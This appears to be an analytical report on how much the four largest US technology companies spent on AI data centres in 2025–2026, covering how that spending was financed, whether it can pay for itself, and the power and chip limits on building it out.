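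| Total | $251 billion | $416 billion | $210 billion | $720–740 billion |

The companies' reports support the 2025 figures. Amazon (2026) reported buying $131.8 billion of property and equipment and acquiring another $2.9 billion through finance leases, for a total of $134.7 billion. Meta (2026) reported $69.7 billion of purchases and $2.5 billion of lease payments. Fortune (2026) gives Alphabet's total as $91.4 billion, which Platformonomics rounds to $91.5 billion.

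Microsoft's figure is harder to calculate because its fiscal year starts in July. The company spent $34.9 billion from July to September 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), and reported spending $37.5 billion from October to December. The calendar-year total of $118 billion therefore implies that it spent $45.6 billion from January to June.

### Why published totals differ

Other totals for the same four companies' 2025 spending are lower. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of $359 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $410 billion.

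The four companies' total falls to $410 billion if Amazon's spending is measured the way Amazon does when it calculates free cash flow. Amazon subtracts what it receives from equipment sales and incentives and leaves out new finance leases, which lowers its spending from $134.7 billion to $128.3 billion.

The $359 billion figure is harder to explain, but finance leases probably account for most of the gap. A finance lease is a long lease that accountants treat as a purchase because the tenant uses the asset for most of its life. Microsoft acquired $29 billion of infrastructure this way in 2025, about a quarter of its total, and Platformonomics notes that many published charts leave it out. Without the finance leases at Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, the total falls to about $382 billion.

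Differences in fiscal years could explain the rest. Microsoft's fiscal 2025 ended in June, so a table that uses it leaves out the $72.4 billion Microsoft spent in the second half of 2025 and includes the second half of 2024, when it was spending far less. Using fiscal 2026, which began in July 2025 and comes to about $145 billion, would be the opposite mistake.

Even the $416 billion figure combines different accounting methods. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease when the lease starts, while Meta counts lease repayments as it makes them. Amazon's figure excludes equipment it had received but not yet paid for, and the value of such equipment grew by $10.2 billion during 2025.

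A total can also be out of date if it adds up forecasts instead of actual spending. In early 2025, Amazon expected to spend just over $100 billion that year, Alphabet about $75 billion and Meta $60–65 billion. Together they spent about a fifth more than they had forecast.

### How much of it was for AI?

None of the four companies publishes a figure for AI alone. The clearest amount to exclude from an estimate of AI spending is the $38.2 billion that Amazon spent in 2025 outside its cloud business, AWS, on things like warehouses, trucks and satellites. Platformonomics says that attributing all of Amazon's capital spending to AWS is the most common error in analyses of the company. AWS's share of that spending fell from 72% in 2025 to 65% in the third quarter of 2026, when it accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion.

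Subtracting the $38.2 billion leaves $378 billion, almost all of it for data centres. This is an upper limit on AI spending, since the companies also run ordinary cloud services, search, YouTube and Facebook. Microsoft's purchases include general-purpose processors (CPUs) as well as GPUs, and some replace worn-out servers.

The growth in spending gives a rough lower estimate of AI's share. Hyperscaler capex was $154 billion in 2023, slightly less than in 2022, according to figures published by Vanguard. If non-AI spending had stayed at that level, AI's share would be the increase since then, about $262 billion in 2025. This could be too low, because some of the 2023 spending was already for AI, or too high, because other spending has also grown. Amazon's spending outside AWS, for example, rose by about $8 billion in 2025.

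AI therefore probably accounted for 60% to 90% of the 2025 total. At Epoch AI's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that spending would pay for 7 to 10 GW of IT power. Not all of that capacity was running by the end of the year, because some of the money went into unfinished buildings.

### Chips, buildings and higher prices

About two thirds of the money buys servers and networking equipment. Alphabet said these made up about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and data centres made up the other 35%. Technical infrastructure accounts for the vast majority of Alphabet's capital spending, so the quarter's $51.4 billion included roughly $33 billion for servers and networking equipment and $18 billion for buildings, power and cooling equipment. Servers and networks make up a similar share, 68%, of Epoch AI's standard rate.

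The share of Microsoft's spending that went on CPUs and GPUs rose from about half in July to September 2025 to about two thirds in the following nine months. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centres seven to 40, so most of each year's spending goes on equipment that the company will have to replace within a few years.

By February 2026 Amazon had received 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips, and more than 500,000 of them were in Project Rainier, the cluster that serves Anthropic. Microsoft (2026) reported adding a gigawatt of capacity between April and June 2026, when its capex was $41 billion. That spending is close to Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, but it isn't a true cost per gigawatt because companies pay for much of a building before it opens.

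Growth in capital spending overstates growth in computing capacity, at least for 2026, because part of the increase is due to higher component prices. In April 2026, Microsoft expected to spend about $190 billion in the calendar year, including about $25 billion due to these higher prices, mainly for memory chips. Without that $25 billion, its planned spending would have been 40% higher than in 2025 instead of 61%. Meta also blamed memory prices when it raised its own spending plan.

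### Why rent doesn't belong in the total

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. Adding these to the hyperscalers' capex would count the same machines twice. Suppose Microsoft buys servers for $10 billion and recovers the money by renting them to OpenAI for $3 billion a year over five years. Adding the purchase and the rent gives $25 billion, but the servers cost only $10 billion.

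The error could be very large. At the end of 2025 Microsoft had $625 billion of contracted sales it had not yet delivered, about 45% of it ($281 billion) from OpenAI. Microsoft will spend much of its capex over the next few years on machines to fulfil those orders.

The safest method is to add up what the equipment's owners spend and ignore rent. The four-company total is then incomplete because it omits Oracle, CoreWeave and xAI, which also own chips but are much smaller. According to Platformonomics, Amazon's capex grew in 2025 by about as much as Oracle had spent on capex in its entire history.

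The total can leave out some spending entirely, as Meta's case shows. Meta treats the cloud capacity it rents as a running cost, not capex. It is also putting up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will rent when they are finished. Outside investors are providing the other 80%, about $33 billion, which may never appear in Meta's capex.

Adding more companies to the total can count the same data centre twice. If Microsoft takes a finance lease on a data centre that another company built, both Microsoft's capex and the builder's spending include that data centre.

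### How the plans kept growing

Companies give investors forecasts of their capex, known as guidance, and update them every quarter. During 2025 these forecasts mostly rose. Alphabet raised its figure from $75 billion in February to $85 billion in July and $91–93 billion in October. Microsoft had predicted $30 billion for July to September and spent almost $5 billion more.

The plans for 2026 were a much bigger surprise. Analysts had expected Alphabet to spend $115–120 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026), but in February 2026 Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript* gave a figure of $175–185 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) put the four companies' combined plans at about $650 billion and called the boom "without a parallel this century".

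| Company | January or February 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | up to $190 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | up to $145 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $190 billion | $175 billion | $170 billion |

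Adding the top of each range in April gives $725 billion, the total that the Financial Times reported. The total has barely grown since then, partly because an accounting change cut Microsoft's figure by $15 billion in July. Microsoft decided that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease used to cover a building's whole expected life and now covers only 60% of it, so more leases will count as ordinary rent, which isn't capex. Microsoft said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. Without this change, the October total would be $735–755 billion.

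The further $5 billion cut in October reflects real delays, because some of the computing capacity Microsoft expected from other companies will be late. 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, reports that some GPU contracts have slipped to the first half of 2027. Microsoft records the full value of a finance lease on the day it starts, so a late start moves the entire amount into the next year. The company spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, after forecasting more than $50 billion.

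The delays seem to come from specialist AI clouds. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites reports that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with these firms, and adds that one of them, IREN, has pushed a revenue target back into 2027. So the cut is a sign of slow supply rather than weak demand, especially as Microsoft still said in July that customers wanted more capacity than it had.

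Meeting the October plans requires very high spending in the fourth quarter. Alphabet spent a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and its plan now implies $63–73 billion in the fourth (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta would need to spend $49–59 billion, at least 40% more than in its record third quarter.

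Amazon may instead exceed its $220 billion figure, which covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald's running total includes finance leases. By that broader measure, Amazon had spent about $180 billion by the end of September, and another quarter like the last would take it to almost $260 billion. The final total for the four companies could therefore be higher than $740 billion. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart is $777 billion.

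The companies have not given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Microsoft expects its capex to grow faster in the first half of 2027, as the delayed capacity arrives, according to 金融界. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. The consensus in Vanguard's chart is about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and roughly the same for each of the following three years.

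By the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, though these cover several years and include energy and inventory as well as data centres. The companies can still change their plans. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in July that if demand weakened, the company could slow its purchases of chips, its largest cost, because they have relatively short lead times.

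### Compared with the economy and earlier booms

The four companies' capex in 2025 equaled about 1.3% of US gross domestic product (GDP), which was roughly $31 trillion. Their 2026 plans come to a little over 2%. Axios put all US business investment, including offices, factories, machines and software, at $4.3 trillion a year in early 2026. The 2025 capex equals almost 10% of that, and the 2026 plans equal 17%.

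These ratios give only a sense of scale, because the spending adds less to American output than the full amount spent. The companies spend worldwide, so some of the money never enters the American economy. Much of the rest pays for imported chips, which GDP leaves out because it measures domestic production. Axios also points out that data centres can displace other projects by using up land and pushing up borrowing costs.

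The closest precedent is the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive. American telecom companies' capital spending peaked in 2000 at around $120 billion, or 1.2% of that year's GDP. As a share of GDP, the four technology companies' capital spending was slightly above that peak in 2025 and will be nearly twice the peak in 2026. If AI accounted for 60 to 90% of the 2025 spending, AI spending alone was at or below the telecom peak that year and will pass it only in 2026.

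Railway building took up a far larger share of the economies that undertook it. At the height of Britain's railway mania in 1847, investment in new lines was roughly 7% of the country's GDP. The four companies would have to spend more than $2 trillion a year to match that share of the American economy, about three times their plans for 2026.

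## Who financed the buildout, and can it pay for itself?

In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta paid for most of their data centres from the profits of their existing businesses. By late 2026 those profits no longer covered the cost. According to Fitzgerald, the companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after paying for capital projects, fell 70%, from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026.

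The most recent quarter was worse than the annual figure suggests. 王 (2026) reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that from July to September 2026, Amazon spent about $33.5 billion more than it took in, Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over, so the four together were about $26 billion short.

Alphabet's shortfall includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine and the cost of building up a stock of chips to sell. Microsoft's surplus would have been smaller if all its computing capacity had arrived on time. S&P Global Ratings expects a group of six companies (these four plus Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until about 2029. The companies increasingly have to fund the buildout from savings, lenders and shareholders, though Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts, "We can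 fund this plan."

### Four ways to borrow

The simplest way to borrow is to sell corporate bonds, as Meta did in October 2025 when it raised $30 billion. Bondholders have a claim on the whole company, so Meta's advertising profits can repay them even if its AI projects fail.

Meta financed its Hyperion campus through a separate company that is building the site. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the company, and Meta owns 20%. The company borrowed most of the money and will repay it from Meta's rent. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover part of the shortfall if it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount. Meta doesn't report the debt as its own, although the guarantee leaves it with some of the risk. It has a similar arrangement in Texas, where it starts paying rent in 2028, a year earlier than at Hyperion.

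Oracle's borrowing depends much more on a single customer, OpenAI. Oracle has to equip the Stargate sites years before OpenAI finishes paying for them, and its profits are far smaller than those of the other large cloud companies. It sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, soon after its contract with OpenAI became public. The contract is worth about $300 billion over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. That is more than OpenAI's annual revenue at its current rate, so Oracle's lenders are relying on OpenAI to grow.

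Specialist AI cloud companies borrow against their chips. CoreWeave raised $7.5 billion this way in 2024. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the chips and rent them to someone else. But chips lose value quickly, so these loans are safe only if the borrower repays them before the chips become obsolete.

OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mainly on selling shares. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May 2026. It went public in November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the rent that AI developers pay cloud companies therefore comes from investors rather than from people who use AI.

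### How a chip maker finances its own sales

Chip makers have also become financiers. In the simplest arrangement, Nvidia invests in a developer, the developer uses the money to buy or rent Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records the sale. OpenAI and Nvidia signed a letter of intent for such a deal in September 2025. OpenAI was to install at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion as each gigawatt came into use. At $10 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would have covered almost 40% of the $26 billion that Epoch AI estimates a gigawatt's servers and networks cost.

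The letter wasn't binding. By early 2026 the plan had shrunk to a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Nvidia then made a bigger commitment in a different form. In August 2026 it signed a deal to support the campus that OpenAI is leasing from SB Energy, SoftBank's subsidiary, in Pike County, Ohio. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, describes the terms, which work as follows:

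1. SB Energy builds and owns the campus, for which it needs to borrow heavily. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders would hesitate to rely on its rent alone.
2. Nvidia guarantees the value of the finished buildings, up to a total of $105 billion. It also invests $1.5 billion in SB Energy, as Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, reported.
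3. In return, only Nvidia may supply chips for the first 4.25 GW of IT power. It has an option on the other 3.75 GW.
4. OpenAI leases the campus for 20 years. It expects the first 800 MW by 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).
5. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price and then try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI then owes Nvidia that money.

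At Epoch AI's standard rate, servers and networks for 4.25 GW would cost about $110 billion, so Nvidia is risking up to $105 billion to secure sales of roughly the same size. OpenAI's promise to repay is worth little, because Nvidia would only have to pay if OpenAI were already in default or insolvent. The safeguards might also fail when Nvidia needed them. If OpenAI collapsed, other developers would probably be cutting back too, making the campus hard to relet or sell, and Nvidia's own sales and the value of its OpenAI shares would also be falling.

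Nvidia's shares fell 5% in July when the Wall Street Journal reported the first version of the guarantee, which was for $250 billion, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia then reduced the guarantee to address investors' concerns.

### What became of OpenAI's 2025 deals?

In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. A year later, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730 billion in signed OpenAI contracts for computing power. The two totals may cover different things, but the gap suggests much of the $1.4 trillion was still a plan.

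| Partner | Announced in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion of computing over five years | Contract in place; Abilene mostly running, other sites under construction |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services | Contract in place |
| Nvidia | At least 10 GW of systems; up to $100 billion of investment | $30 billion stake, plus the Ohio guarantee |
| AMD | 6 GW of chips; OpenAI may receive up to 160 million AMD shares | OpenAI renting 457 MW of AMD chips from another company |
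| Broadcom | 10 GW of chips designed by OpenAI | Apparently no signed contract of known value |

The AMD deal included an unusual form of supplier finance. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy AMD shares for a cent each as OpenAI installed more chips and AMD's share price rose, which was in effect a discount paid in shares. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to rent AMD chips from the cloud company TensorWave for six years. If that capacity counts towards the 6 GW in the AMD deal, it covers about 8% of the total.

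The last row is an inference. Oracle, Microsoft, CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras account for about $592 billion of the $730 billion, and Amazon could account for the rest. If so, the total does not appear to include a large Broadcom contract, though AIStockWire may not count direct purchases of chips.

The announcements also overlapped. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were to supply 26 GW of hardware between them, but much of it would go into data centres that Oracle and others had already announced.

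It isn't clear how much OpenAI could cancel. The company doesn't yet publish accounts, and its suppliers' documents don't give cancellation terms for $688 billion of the contracts.

### Does supplier money inflate demand?

Critics call these arrangements circular (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). They worry that the money a supplier puts into its customers comes back as sales, which makes demand look stronger than it is. Higher sales raise the supplier's share price and make further investments easier. The process can also reverse, as it did for telecom equipment makers such as Lucent, which lent to customers in the late 1990s and lost money when those customers failed.

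Nvidia has replied that it doesn't rely on financing its customers to increase sales, and that the companies it invests in get most of their money from others. Altman answered doubts about OpenAI's commitments by saying the company's revenue would grow to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

Nvidia's reply is fair for the deals completed so far. Its $30 billion stake is equal to about 4% of the value of OpenAI's signed contracts, so it can't explain most of OpenAI's demand. That could change with the Ohio project, where Nvidia may help arrange up to $350 billion of financing for OpenAI's chip purchases, in addition to the guarantee. If it does, a large share of OpenAI's future orders will depend on Nvidia's support.

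### How long do the chips last?

A company that buys a server doesn't count the whole cost against its profit that year. It spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the machine, which accountants call depreciation:

yearly depreciation = purchase price ÷ years of use

Alphabet's $51.4 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 included roughly $33 billion for servers and networking equipment. Depreciated over the six years that Alphabet assumes, this equipment costs $5.5 billion a year, but it would cost $11 billion a year if depreciated over three.

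A full year of server purchases at that quarter's rate would add $22 billion of yearly depreciation with a six-year life, or $44 billion with a three-year life. Google's cloud business made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the quarter, equivalent to about $44 billion a year. So for each year of purchases, the shorter life would add $22 billion a year to Alphabet's depreciation, or half of that profit. The comparison is rough because many of these servers run search and DeepMind's research instead of serving cloud customers.

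Changing the assumption wouldn't affect Alphabet's cash, since it has already paid for the machines. But if they do become useless after three years, Alphabet will have to replace them twice as often to keep the same capacity.

Some investors, notably Michael Burry, argue that six years is too long an estimate of a chip's useful life when Nvidia releases a better chip every year or so. In 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. But an old chip is still worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. When Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 ends, for example, the oldest chips there will be almost five years old. Because the lease can be cancelled, it is only weak evidence of a long useful life, but Anthropic agreed to pay a high price for chips that were already up to two years old.

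### How much revenue is enough?

The table estimates how much $100 billion of AI data centres would have to earn each year to cover their costs. It uses Epoch AI's split of spending between computers and buildings. The other assumptions are that buildings last 20 years, that investors want 10% a year on the money still tied up (half the total, on average), and that electricity, staff and repairs cost $2 billion.

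| Yearly cost | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networks ($68 billion) | $11.3 billion | $22.7 billion |
| Land, buildings and power ($32 billion) | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Return to investors | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Electricity, staff and repairs | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | about $20 billion | about $31 billion |

Assuming the four companies' other capital spending stayed at its 2023 level, their AI spending from 2024 to 2026 would total about $935 billion, including what they still plan to spend in 2026. Once all of that capacity was running, it would need to earn about $190 billion a year, or $290 billion if the servers lasted only three years. Both annual figures exclude the cost of software engineers, sales staff and model development.

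| Business | Latest revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud | $46 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 39% in a year |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 48% in a year |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 103% in a year |
| Anthropic | $81 billion a year, annualised | $9 billion at the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI | about $50 billion a year, annualised | Flat from September to November |

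The three cloud businesses' combined revenue in the third quarter was $39 billion higher than a year before. That is equivalent to almost $160 billion a year, or about five sixths of the $190 billion. Not all of the increase came from AI, and Google's figure includes sales of its own chips, but much of the new capacity was still unfinished. The cloud businesses are also profitable. Amazon's made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the quarter, after depreciation. Meta is the hardest to judge because it sells no cloud services and has to earn its money back mainly through better advertising.

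The developers pay much of their revenue to cloud providers as rent, so adding it to the providers' own revenue would count some of the money twice. But it shows whether two of the providers' biggest customers can afford the computing capacity they have ordered.

### Can the developers pay?

Annualised revenue, or run rate, is a recent period's sales projected over a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that Anthropic's was $65 billion at the end of July. It was $81 billion in a November filing, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). This growth is very fast, but slower than in the first quarter of the year, when the run rate more than tripled.

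OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't directly comparable. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Because of this difference, the $70 billion that the press reported for OpenAI in September had been adjusted to match Anthropic's method, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

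Anthropic's accounts suggest that selling AI can be a good business. In the last quarter of 2025, the company took in about 67 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that this had risen to just over two dollars by the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion and computing cost $5.6 billion. The company had free cash flow of $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026. Answering customers' requests cost $2.4 billion, about 15% of revenue, and research cost several times as much.

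Those results mostly came before Anthropic's largest bills. Anthropic has committed about $442 billion under contracts it can't cancel for convenience, although it can leave some of them if the supplier fails to deliver. In June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, and many can leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A price war or a popular rival could reduce Anthropic's revenue within months while most of its costs stayed the same.

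OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its annualised revenue did not grow between the end of September and the end of November, and its quarterly results were running almost 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). It will need several times its present revenue to pay for what it has ordered. It is also trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation it has cut from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to 中财网's *OpenAI增长失速拖累科技股 AI估值泡沫风险凸显* (2026).

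### Is it a bubble?

A bubble is a rise in prices far beyond what future earnings can justify. Many investors began to suspect one in autumn 2026:

- **8 October:** AI shares fell after the news that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, not $70 billion, as Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reported.
- **29 October:** Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, the worst day in its history, wiping out $500 billion of market value. Amazon's fell about 7% that evening.
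- **4 December:** Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8% after a report on OpenAI's missed revenue targets, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). By then the Nasdaq index, which is dominated by technology companies, had fallen more than 10% since early October.

*The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026), which Truthdig reprinted from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank, called the November falls "a good beginning".

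The falls are weaker evidence than they look, because each had other causes. The October correction to OpenAI's revenue reflected a difference in accounting, not lost sales. Alphabet's search business had grown by 12%, below the 15% analysts expected, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Nvidia's fall in December also followed a report that it might file its quarterly accounts late. In the middle of the slump, Anthropic sold its shares above its proposed price range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). That was a strong result, though below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion expected in late October.

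The best argument against a bubble is that customers are using the capacity as fast as companies can build it. In October 2026 Hood said that Microsoft still had "demand that exceeds supply", whereas the telecom companies had more supply than demand after their boom. Microsoft's contracted future sales had reached $677 billion, 73% more than a year earlier. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 was 3.5 times what it had been at the start of the year, and You and Bye think hardly any company of their size has ever grown so fast.

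Today's shortage of computing capacity doesn't guarantee a profit on data centres that open in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of computing contracts that AIStockWire tracks. Full data centres don't rule out a bubble, because a customer that has raised too much money from optimistic investors can fill them for a while.

OpenAI's contracts are therefore the most likely source of trouble. If OpenAI paid late or asked for smaller contracts, Microsoft could probably rent the chips to customers who are already waiting. Oracle would have a harder time, because all of the roughly $300 billion in Oracle contracts that AIStockWire counted are with OpenAI, and most of the data centres Oracle needs to fulfil them are still under construction.

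## What limits how fast computing capacity can grow?

The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing fast, but more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold that year, when Nvidia's H100 was new, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The world's total stock of AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, but if sales keep growing at their current pace, the stock's growth will eventually slow to the same rate.

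Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The main physical limits on growth are electricity, chips, memory and construction, and builders also need local permission.

### Waiting for the grid

CSIS, a Washington think tank, says electricity limits the growth of American computing capacity before any other constraint does. A utility may have to build substations, transmission lines or power plants before it can connect a large data centre. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait can be as long as seven years, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*.

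American utilities had little reason to expand before the AI boom. Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant, told Fortune (2026) that the industry "got out of practice" during 25 years of nearly flat demand. He attributes about half of the new growth in demand to data centres and the rest to uses such as electric vehicles, heating and factories.

Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that the United States has enough energy and that the hard part is connecting data centres to it. Utilities build grids for the hours of highest demand, such as hot afternoons, so the grids have spare capacity most of the time. Data centres could use this capacity if they agreed to cut back during those hours, an arrangement called demand response. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) cites a study which found that the existing grid could supply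 another 76 GW if data centres reduced their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, with partial cuts during about 85 hours a year.

Google has agreed to reduce its data centres' power use in Indiana and Tennessee when the grid is strained. But technology companies objected when PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed making such cuts compulsory if too few data centres volunteered. Epoch AI warns that the estimate of 76 GW of new demand the grid could serve this way may be too optimistic, because nobody has tried demand response on close to that scale.

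### Why builders turned to gas

Many builders avoid the wait for grid power by generating their own electricity from natural gas, as xAI did with its turbines in Memphis. Enverus, an energy research firm, reports that small turbines, engines and fuel cells typically start running within 18 to 24 months. A large combined-cycle plant, which uses its own waste heat to generate extra electricity, can take up to 80 months.

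Equipment that is available sooner is often less efficient, and small turbines can cost over 50% more than combined-cycle ones. Builders accept this because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in a leading data centre cost about ten times as much as its power.

A rough calculation shows why opening sooner matters more than the price of electricity. At Epoch AI's standard rate, servers and networks for one gigawatt cost $26 billion, or about $4.3 billion a year over six years. If electricity costs a tenth of that annual amount, tripling its price would add almost $900 million a year. Cleanview estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity can earn $10–12 billion a year, so opening one month earlier would bring in about enough revenue to cover the added electricity cost for a year.

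Developers have therefore bought generators from unlikely suppliers. Cleanview found a data centre that will use engines from a company that normally equips cruise ships. Another developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product.

Analysts initially underestimated the market for on-site power. In October 2025 the investment bank Jefferies put the potential market for on-site gas turbines at 8–10 GW through 2030 (S&P Global, 2025). Five months later, data centres had plans for about 114 GW of on-site gas generation, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), but only 2 GW was running worldwide and about 7.5 GW was under construction. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) lists 75 GW of firm orders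 for on-site power by September 2026.

Many plans for on-site generation may fail or be delayed. Enverus expects on-site generation to serve only 22.5 GW of new American data-centre demand from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of the total. It also calculates that industrial sites with their own power need almost a quarter more generating capacity than they use, which adds to the cost.

On-site generation also involves a wait for gas turbines. In May 2025 GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, had orders and reservations for 50 GW of turbines, according to Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025). By July 2026 it had 116 GW and was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). The company plans to make 24 GW a year by 2028, and even at that rate the backlog would take almost five years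 to fill.

Manufacturers of gas turbines and close substitutes are expanding, however. Jefferies now expects the world's yearly supply to grow by over 80%, to more than 125 GW by 2030, according to Latitude Media. About 46 GW of that would come from companies that make on-site equipment for data centres.

### Is power really the limit?

Epoch AI disagreed with CSIS in December 2025, arguing that power shortages would delay American data centres by months, not years. It assumed that AI would need about 100 GW in the United States by 2030. In its view, gas could supply a large part of this, and demand response could provide tens of gigawatts more. Installing solar panels at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW of capacity in five years, but Epoch AI counted only a fifth of that because sunlight is intermittent.

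Both sides agree that builders will pay extra to get electricity sooner, but they disagree about how much time the money can save. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Total computing capacity kept growing fast, and most of the delayed gigawatt sites were late by months. But some finished structures at Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion sites may have no power until 2028. Power shortages can delay a particular site by more than a year without stopping the industry as a whole.

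### Chips and memory

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Mujtaba reports in *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects shortages to last into 2027 and beyond. A fab, or chip factory, takes two to three years to build, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Three new TSMC fabs for 3-nanometre chips should start volume production, one in Taiwan in early 2027, one in Arizona in late 2027 and one in Japan in 2028.

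TSMC raised its planned 2026 capital spending to $60–64 billion in July and promised another $100 billion for Arizona, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its finance chief said he foresaw no bottlenecks in the expansion itself. But Wei said that developing a new generation of chips, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years.

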